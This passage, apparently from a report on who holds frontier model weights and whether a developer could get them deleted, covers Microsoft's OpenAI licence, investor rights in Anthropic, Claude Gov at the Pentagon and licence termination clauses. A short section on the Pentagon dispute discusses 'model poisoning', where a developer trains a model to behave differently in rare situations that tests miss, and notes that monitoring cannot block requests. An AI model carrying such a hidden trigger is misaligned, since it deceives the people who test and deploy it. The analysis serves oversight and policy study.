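| 1 | Claude or a closed OpenAI model in an AWS AI Factory | AWS, probably over its own link | Power and a working connection, or entry for AWS's technicians |
| 2 | Gemini on an air-gapped system that Google runs | Google's staff, on site | Entry to the building |
| 3 | Gemini on an air-gapped system that a partner runs | The partner's staff, on site | Entry to the building, on top of the partner's help |
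| 4 | Gemini-based models on Apple's servers | Apple | The whole job, as far as anyone has disclosed |
| 5 | Weights that a business customer runs under a licence | The customer's administrators | The whole job, including finding backups and copies that employees have made |

The widest gap in the ranking is between the third and fourth designs, because in the last two a customer can obstruct a deletion simply by doing nothing. In the first three, it would have to do something conspicuous, such as barring technicians from the building.

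Apple ranks just ahead of the licensed customers because Google has only one company to deal with, and that company has much experience controlling its own servers. The order could change if the terms became public or if Apple's phones turned out to hold copies too.

Customers choose between these designs partly based on how much they fear losing access. A bank that trusts AWS to keep the service running can accept an AI Factory, while a company that expects a dispute or a change in export rules has reason to insist on holding the weights itself. The customers most likely to refuse a deletion request are therefore also the most likely to have a copy that only they can delete.

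## What rights over weights do investors have?

An investor has rights over a developer's weights only if the developer has granted them in a contract; owning shares is not enough. Microsoft has both a large stake in OpenAI and a licence to use its models that runs for years, so OpenAI would have to deal with Microsoft if it wanted one of those models deleted. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic, but no published agreement gives either company a right to Claude's weights as an investor.

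### How Microsoft got OpenAI's models

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about them in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), each deal covered technology as well as investment. Microsoft got "know-how", an exclusive licence to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside the company. Nadella said access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

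One of the trial exhibits shows that Microsoft received model files, which a licence alone doesn't prove. In October 2020 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, texted Musk about the exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," he wrote, as quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI said that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft, which suggests that the deliveries continued.

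The early agreements limited Microsoft's access through a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to future models. Even this clause, as GeekWire describes it, would have let OpenAI withhold new models rather than recall old ones.

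In January 2025, Microsoft said it had "rights to OpenAI IP (inclusive of model and infrastructure)" for use in products such as its assistant Copilot, under a contract that ran through 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). IP is intellectual property, which here includes trade secrets such as weights.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. After the reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises the agreement and divides Microsoft's rights into two main groups.

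Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They now include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase OpenAI did not explain.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research end sooner. They last through 2030, or until a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that happens first. OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems.

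Some models count as research too. OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. It then wrote that "beyond that" research does not include model architecture, weights, inference code or fine-tuning code (the software for training a finished model further), and that Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. The summary sorts OpenAI's property roughly like this:

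| OpenAI's property | Counts as research? | How long Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture of released models, with the code to run and fine-tune them | No | Probably through 2032 |
| Models meant only for internal use or research | Yes | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI |
| Confidential methods for developing models | Yes | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI |
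| Data centre hardware and software | No | No date given |
| Consumer hardware | Outside the agreement | Microsoft has no rights |

The items OpenAI excluded from research are those Microsoft needs to run a model without OpenAI and adapt it to new uses. They don't include the methods for training a new model from scratch, which presumably count as research. So from 2031 at the latest, Microsoft could keep running OpenAI's released models but would no longer have rights to the methods used to train them.

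The wording leaves room for dispute. Glenn K. Lockwood, in his notes on the agreement, says the terms separating research from non-research IP are unclear. OpenAI attached the 2032 date to Microsoft's rights to "models and products" but gave no date for weights, writing only that Microsoft "retains" its rights to them. Both sets of rights probably end together, because a right to a model would be of little use without its weights.

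It is also unclear how long Microsoft's rights last when a model changes category. If OpenAI used a model internally for months before selling it, Microsoft's rights would presumably extend to 2032 on release. The answer is less clear if OpenAI retired a model and kept it only for its own researchers. OpenAI could argue that the model had become research and that Microsoft's rights would end by 2030, but Microsoft would be unlikely to accept that OpenAI could shorten a licence by retiring the model.

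Microsoft may also use OpenAI's IP to develop its own AGI. Until OpenAI declares AGI, models developed this way are subject to limits on computing power, but OpenAI described these limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft could therefore develop new models based partly on OpenAI's weights or methods, and it would still have them after deleting every file OpenAI had delivered.

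### What changed in April 2026

The companies amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Microsoft would keep its licence to IP "for models and products through 2032", but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap.

| Terms | Microsoft's rights to models | Exclusive? | Effect of AGI |
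|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Through 2030 | Yes | Would have cut off access to future models |
| October 2025 | Through 2032 | Until AGI | Would end exclusivity and research rights, but not rights to models |
| April 2026 | Through 2032 | No | Not mentioned for the licence |

Microsoft lost exclusivity but can still do everything it could before with its copies. OpenAI can now make similar arrangements with others, so more companies could hold copies of the weights. In February 2026, the two companies still said in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) that Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, through which other software sends a model self-contained requests, and that even requests arising from a partnership with Amazon would run on Azure. Since April, OpenAI has been free to serve all its products on any cloud.

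Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. Running OpenAI's models on those chips would put weights in Amazon's data centres, even if Amazon never invested.

It is unclear whether the October definitions survived the April amendment, but some evidence suggests they did. OpenAI presented the April deal as an amended agreement, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. OpenAI also reused the phrase "models and products" with the same end date. In February, the companies had confirmed that the October terms still applied, including the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it.

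OpenAI's April announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's research rights, the expert panel that was to verify AGI, or safety guardrails. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had depended on the panel, but they now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) concluded from the new deal that the AGI arrangement had ended. If the panel no longer exists, nobody can end the research rights early by verifying AGI, and the rights may run through 2030 regardless or may already have ended.

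Microsoft's right to the weights of released models is probably the most certain part of the October terms. If its licence to "models" excluded the weights, Microsoft would have to rebuild its OpenAI business, and neither company has suggested that. Its rights to internal models are much less certain.

### What the companies have not published

All these terms come from short announcements, and neither company appears to have published the contract. Even Musk had trouble finding out what it contained. In May 2023 he arranged for his lawyer to visit OpenAI's headquarters and read documents about its relationship with Microsoft. The Verge describes a text message in which he wrote that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

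Musk's lawsuit made many documents public, but they mostly concern money and corporate control. GeekWire found an OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire quotes no clause on delivering weights or on what happens to them when Microsoft's licence ends, and it cautions that Musk's side chose the documents to support his claims. The Verge's list of exhibits from 29 and 30 April 2026 does not include the licence either.

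Nadella testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). An advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Because the verdict rested on timing, it did not clarify what the licence allowed Microsoft to do.

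OpenAI's stock market filing may eventually reveal more. The company has filed confidentially for a share offering, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), and does not appear to have released a public version. A company that goes public in the US normally has to attach its most important contracts, which would probably include the Microsoft agreement. OpenAI could still black out the passages about weights, as Anthropic did with chip prices.

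The undisclosed terms that matter most for deletion are whether OpenAI must deliver every model or only those Microsoft requests, whether OpenAI can end the licence early, whether it can require Microsoft to stop using a particular model, and whether Microsoft must erase its copies after 2032.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic on a similar scale. EconoTimes reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion as of its latest quarterly filing and that Google has an option to buy another $10 billion of shares. Amazon had earlier announced that it would invest $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow.

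An investor such as Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic owns Claude's weights. Amazon's shares may rise in value because Claude sells well, but they do not entitle Amazon to download the weights, just as a shareholder in an airline cannot take one of its aircraft.

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes Class N shares, which "strategic business partners" mainly hold. These shares have the same economic rights as those sold to the public but carry no vote except where the law requires one. They generally become voting shares if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A partner with only Class N shares could not use an ordinary shareholder vote to obtain a model or to prevent Anthropic from deleting one.

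Any right to the weights would have to come from a commercial contract. The exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus include an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement and the financing agreements, but Rijo identifies none of them as a licence to Claude. The blacked-out passages could contain a relevant clause, but they are unlikely to contain a broad licence like Microsoft's. Companies are not allowed to black out material terms, and a right to run Anthropic's models for years would surely be material.

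Amazon holds Claude's weights as a cloud provider that resells Claude through Bedrock. Its shares in Anthropic are legally separate from its copies of the weights, so if it sold all its shares, the Bedrock contract would presumably continue.

The investments could still make Anthropic slower to ask for a deletion. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic withdrew its best-selling model everywhere, it would lose sales and might miss a target. Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity, so removing a model should affect that funding less.

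### Licences that came with a start-up's staff

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft set up a subsidiary for him and his colleagues within a day. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated hiring the team would cost about $25 billion. Nadella said in an interview at the time that Microsoft had the rights to continue OpenAI's work itself if OpenAI disappeared. The board reinstated Altman a few days later, so Microsoft did not have to continue the work on its own.

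In 2024 large companies made similar deals with smaller developers:

- In March, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. It reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for the licence.
- In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team. It also licensed Adept's technology, including its models and some of its data.
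- In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with some of their researchers. Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its current language models.

If these companies had bought the start-ups outright, they would have owned the weights, and there would have been no separate developer to ask for them back. Under a licence, the start-up still owned its models and could in principle enforce whatever terms it had agreed. But it had lost many of the people who understood the models, and it needed the licence money. None of the companies has published terms on returning or deleting the weights. The models were soon out of date, so the question may never have come up.

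Character.AI's licence covered only the technology the company had at the time, whereas Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI covers models that OpenAI has yet to make.

### If OpenAI wanted a model gone in 2027

If OpenAI released a model in 2026 and decided in 2027 that the model was too dangerous to exist, it could end its own service and erase its own files. Microsoft would probably have no veto, because the approval rights that GeekWire found in the 2019 memo concern OpenAI's structure and finances. But nobody has published the current version of those rights.

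Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's "models and products", which include released models, runs through 2032. The published terms contain no exception for a model that OpenAI has retired or regrets releasing. On their face, they would let Microsoft keep running such a model for another five years, and OpenAI could ask Microsoft to delete it but could not insist.

OpenAI's best argument might rest on the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" in the October terms. It could claim that guardrails must include stopping a model that turns out to be dangerous. But OpenAI's summary applies the phrase to models made after AGI, so the argument would be weak for a model made before AGI, and the April announcement did not repeat the phrase. The contract itself may contain a stronger safety clause. The companies negotiated over AGI for years and may well have considered what to do about a dangerous model,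 and a public summary could easily omit what they agreed.

OpenAI would be only slightly better off if the model had never been on sale. The model would count as research, but Microsoft's research rights also run beyond 2027, assuming they survived the April amendment. Those rights would end early only if the expert panel still existed and verified AGI. Microsoft would then lose its rights to OpenAI's internal models, perhaps including the most capable ones, but keep its rights to every model already on the market.

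Microsoft might agree to delete the model anyway. It owns a large part of OpenAI and would share in the damage if the model caused a disaster, and its own customers would blame it for selling a model that OpenAI had declared unsafe. But Microsoft would lose its sales of the model and would have to replace it in every product that used it. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft might also shrink if OpenAI's revenue fell. Microsoft would probably comply quickly if OpenAI showed it clear evidence of danger. If the danger were speculative, Microsoft would have good commercial reasons to ask for more proof, and its contract appears to let it wait.

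Even if Microsoft agreed to delete the model, it would have to decide what counted as the model. Microsoft may have its own fine-tuned versions, or smaller models trained on the original's answers. The published terms do not establish whether OpenAI has any claim to these, and some of them might have the same dangerous abilities as the original.

If Microsoft refused to delete its copies and OpenAI had no stronger clause to rely on, OpenAI could wait for the licence to expire. From January 2033 Microsoft would need a new agreement to keep using the model, but neither company has disclosed whether Microsoft would then have to delete the files.

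## Which copies do governments hold, and who controls them?

Governments also have frontier models, often on networks that the developer cannot reach. The fullest public account of such an arrangement comes from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and had ordered its staff to remove all the company's products.

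Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude gets onto military systems and what Anthropic can do with it afterwards.

### How Claude gets onto military systems

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, according to an earlier opinion in the case, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. AWS joined Palantir and Anthropic in announcing the partnership, so it probably stores at least some of the copies. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the military used Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System to sort and analyse information.

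Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. These presumably have their own weights, because they behave differently from commercial Claude. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial model in 2025 and found it refused some prompts. If Anthropic deleted a commercial model, it would have to deal separately with any Claude Gov model based on it.

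Anthropic does little more than supply the model. From the district court's account, a new version of Claude Gov goes through roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model's security and evaluate it independently. The testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers.
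3. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model for operational use.
4. The model runs unchanged until the Pentagon approves a replacement.

Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises the tests. It responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Before the dispute, the government trusted Anthropic enough to expand these arrangements. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Several agencies can share one installation, so adding users did not necessarily add copies of the weights.

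### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Lin found no dispute that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model that the Pentagon has deployed. It can't send a software update either, because changing Claude means training a new model, which then has to pass the Pentagon's tests.

Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. On the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene while someone is using the model.

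Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had tried to use Claude for something the policy banned, Claude might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic could not have stopped the officer by technical means and might never have found out.

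Most of these findings rest on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it had no control, since the Pentagon called the company dangerous on the ground that it did. But the government runs the systems and could have offered evidence against the executives' statements if they were wrong. It offered none, and its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the tests. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company made the same argument to an appeals court in Washington in April, denying that it had any kind of "kill switch".

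The findings cover national security systems. They don't establish what Anthropic could do about commercial Claude at a civilian agency, which may access it through an ordinary cloud service.

The lack of access that cleared Anthropic of having a back door also prevents it from deleting Claude Gov from a military system. Anthropic would struggle even to find out whether the model was still running, because it cannot send test requests on a classified network as it can to Bedrock. It would have to rely on what the Pentagon or a contractor told it.

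### What the Pentagon feared

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

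Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during combat operations if the company believed the military had crossed its red lines. He also expected the model to "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and wrote that the Pentagon would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

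Michael had some reason to be uneasy. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

A commander cannot safely plan around a tool that its maker might switch off, and a company that objects to a use has a motive to do so. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His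 concern is reasonable even if Anthropic has no kill switch, because a contractual ban can still lead to a lawsuit or to the supplier withholding its next model.

But the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risks of new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

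The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might deliver a new model with hidden flaws, which government lawyers called "model poisoning". The district court answered that the Pentagon tests every model and decides when to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate.

That was probably enough to decide the case, because the Pentagon had given no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage a model. The fear is harder to dismiss on technical grounds, because tests reveal only the behaviour that the testers' prompts bring out, and a developer could train a model to behave differently in some rare situation. Although Anthropic has no power over Claude Gov after delivery, it decides beforehand what the weights will be.

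### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that Hegseth had designated it under two separate statutes, so it had to bring two cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows the Washington case.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
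| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| What comes next | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

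Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which covers an adversary who might secretly sabotage a system. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

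The Washington court ruled the opposite way under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

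Katsas's worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote access. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and that behavior stays in the weights when they are copied onto a network with no outside connection. The model could therefore refuse a task when a soldier needs it, even if nobody at Anthropic had accessed it since delivery.

By 20 November, the full Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

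Neither case concerns who owns the weights or whether anyone must delete them. Anthropic wanted the government to lift the designations and never asked for Claude Gov back. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

### The order to remove Claude in 180 days

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its leaders to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days. The order also applied to defence contractors. Counting from 5 March, the deadline was 1 September. (Bot Mutiny dates the order to 6 March.)

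This was close to the easiest possible case for removal. The organisation using the model wanted it gone, and its most senior official had said so publicly. Anthropic did not resist the removal itself, and Amodei had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help take Claude off the Pentagon's systems. Hegseth had announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, so the military had time to switch.

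Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked the designation in the California case, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other suppliers if it did so lawfully. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could also keep excluding Anthropic under the law behind that designation. According to Axios, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

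TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), relaying a Breaking Defense report, says that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. TechNews says this is earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, so the Pentagon may have given itself more time by then.

The Pentagon as a whole was late to stop using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials expected to finish moving their classified work to other models within weeks. According to 정, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. 정 puts the delay at about two months, though the dates suggest a little over one, and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

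The Pentagon took up to 214 days to stop using a model it wanted to be rid of. Most of that time probably went into finding replacements and rebuilding systems around them, because erasing files is much faster. In an emergency, the Pentagon could have switched Claude off much sooner and accepted the disruption. But a developer that wanted a model gone quickly would be asking a customer that still wanted to use it to accept that disruption, possibly during a war.

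### Did anyone erase the weights?

No public source appears to report that anyone erased the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The accounts describe officials ending the use of Claude and moving work to other models, neither of which means the copies were erased.

Civilian agencies acted within days of the president's announcement, and their records show how many ways there are to remove a model without deleting it. The district court lists these measures, among others:

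- GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform for federal staff.
- The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude.
- The Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to "pull Claude off the website" and make sure nobody could use it.
- Offices of the Department of Commerce removed Anthropic's products from their systems.

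Many of these agencies probably never had any weights to delete, because they used Claude through a cloud service. Most of these measures would have been easy to reverse once the injunction took effect.

The Pentagon's order was stronger because it called for removing a product "from all DoW systems and networks." On a natural reading, that should include erasing any model files on the Pentagon's own disks. But if the files were on a contractor's or cloud company's servers, the Pentagon could have complied by cutting the connection. That company would then decide what happened to the files, subject to its agreement with Anthropic.

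A contractor might have had good reason to keep its copies. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the California case gave assurances that the directives would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, including other federal agencies. They also said the designation would not stop a contractor from using a generally licensed Claude model to write software for a military system. A cloud company that served Claude Gov to a civilian agency as well as the Pentagon could therefore have kept its copy after the Pentagon left.

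The Pentagon may not have wanted every copy gone. Michael told Anthropic on 4 March, two days after his memorandum, that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos. The government was also auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and would have needed to keep the files until the audit ended. This doesn't prove that any copies survived, but it makes the October announcement weak evidence that none did.

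Anthropic's right to insist on deletion would depend on agreements that are not public. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that it did so after the designation, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost any federal contracts. Where Palantir or a cloud company supplied Claude to the Pentagon, that company's contracts may contain the terms for returning the model, and Anthropic may have no direct claim against the Pentagon.

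### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

OpenAI has put model weights on a government computer. In January 2025 it announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, was to share the model with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

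Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025. OpenAI staff reportedly took the weights of its o3 model to the laboratory on physical drives. A developer that delivers weights this way knows exactly when it handed them over and who received them, which is more than Mistral knew about its leaked model. But the delivery gives OpenAI no way to access the files afterwards.

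The laboratory's administrators run Venado, so OpenAI would depend on them to delete the model. OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise on the project, and the laboratory might let them watch the deletion. The laboratory probably wouldn't return the disks, because the government normally treats storage that has been part of a classified system as classified too. To get rid of the weights, the laboratory would erase or destroy the disks.

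Los Alamos is a simpler case than Claude Gov in one respect, because the weights went to one known machine, while Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through several companies and ended up in multiple systems. If the laboratory treats the model like its other software, it will have made backups, but its staff should be able to find them.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

At the end of February 2026, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI described the arrangement as cloud-only and said it would not put models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as drones. It also said it would run its own safety software around the models and keep staff with security clearances involved.

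If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A company that runs the safety software can probably block requests, and perhaps shut the model down. This is close to the power Michael feared Anthropic had, although OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon's wording on lawful uses and Michael did not regard OpenAI as hostile.

In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", according to the district court's summary. He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is not strong evidence that the protections are weak. The full contract would settle the question, but it is not public.

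The term "cloud-only" also does not specify who could delete the weights. OpenAI could delete them itself only if its staff had administrator rights on the machines that store them. Running the safety software does not require those rights.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who runs the model | How the developer could get the copy deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov at the Pentagon, until October 2026 | With the Pentagon or its contractors, probably on cloud companies' servers | The Pentagon and its contractors | Ask them; Anthropic has no access |
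| OpenAI's o-series at Los Alamos | On the laboratory's supercomputer | The laboratory | Ask the laboratory; cleared OpenAI staff might be able to watch |
| OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon | In a cloud; whose disks is not public | OpenAI runs the safety software; the rest is not public | Possibly stop the model itself, then ask whoever administers the disks |

Official confirmation of similar copies elsewhere is rare. Google's customers for air-gapped systems include government agencies in Singapore, but Google's announcement does not establish which of them have Gemini or what they use it for.

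The Pentagon is acquiring more models. 정 reports that it has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI while moving away from Anthropic. Vincent describes some of the new models as "military-tuned", which suggests that someone has trained them further for military use. If that training used classified material, the weights could reveal some of it and might be classified themselves. The developer could not then expect the Pentagon to return the weights or let most of the developer's staff see them, so it could only ask the Pentagon to destroy them.

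## What do contracts say about returning or destroying copies?

The main contracts between frontier developers and their partners, such as Microsoft's licence from OpenAI and AWS's contract to run Claude in Bedrock, are not public. No frontier developer appears to have filed a weights licence with the SEC.

The companies try to keep such terms private. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers computing power that OpenAI rents. Even the agreement's existence is confidential, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file the terms with the SEC, though OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. CoreWeave filed the agreement with many passages blacked out.

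The public evidence therefore comes from the licences people accept when they download a model, contracts for renting computing power, and companies' standard terms. None of these is quite like Anthropic's contract with AWS. A developer offers a download licence to anyone who wants the model, and in a rental contract the developer is the customer. But all of these contracts use much the same clauses, and the published ones show what a developer gets when it has not negotiated special terms.

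### How a licence ends

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* cover models whose weights anyone can download. Both agreements take effect when the user accepts them and have no end date, but Meta and Google can each terminate theirs if the user breaches any term. A user who sues Meta for infringement over Llama also loses the Llama licence. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has the same termination wording as the Llama 3.2 licence.

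Some developers give up even this much by releasing weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants users permanent, irrevocable rights under copyright. A developer that uses Apache 2.0 alone has no way to demand the weights back. NVIDIA's page for DiffusionGemma, another of Google's models, lists Apache 2.0 alongside the Gemma terms.

Commercial licences more often run for a fixed time, as Microsoft's does through 2032. In a licence for models of how cells behave, the biology research organisation Arc Institute gives the customer a "Commercial Period" that ends when the licence expires or one side terminates it.

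CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI lasts as long as any order under it. Either company may end it early if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it in time. CoreWeave blacked out the next sentence of the agreement, which may list other grounds.

Some contracts let a company leave without accusing the other of anything, as Anthropic's computing agreements with SpaceX do on 90 days' notice.

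Many contracts also allow a wind-down period, during which the service continues after termination. CoreWeave must keep OpenAI's servers running for a period whose length CoreWeave redacted, and must give at least two weeks' written notice before they stop. OpenAI can ask for a shorter minimum period. The wind-down gives OpenAI, as the customer, time to move its models elsewhere and erase what it leaves behind.

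In a contract with a cloud company that resells the model, a wind-down period would mainly protect the cloud company's customers. A developer that believed its model was dangerous would have to wait while the cloud company kept selling it. The Llama and Gemma clauses allow no such period, so the user has to stop using the model as soon as the licence ends.

### What the holder must erase

Return-or-destroy clauses are common in confidentiality agreements. A company might once have complied by handing back a box of documents, but a company that sends back model weights still has its own copy, so only the duty to destroy is useful.

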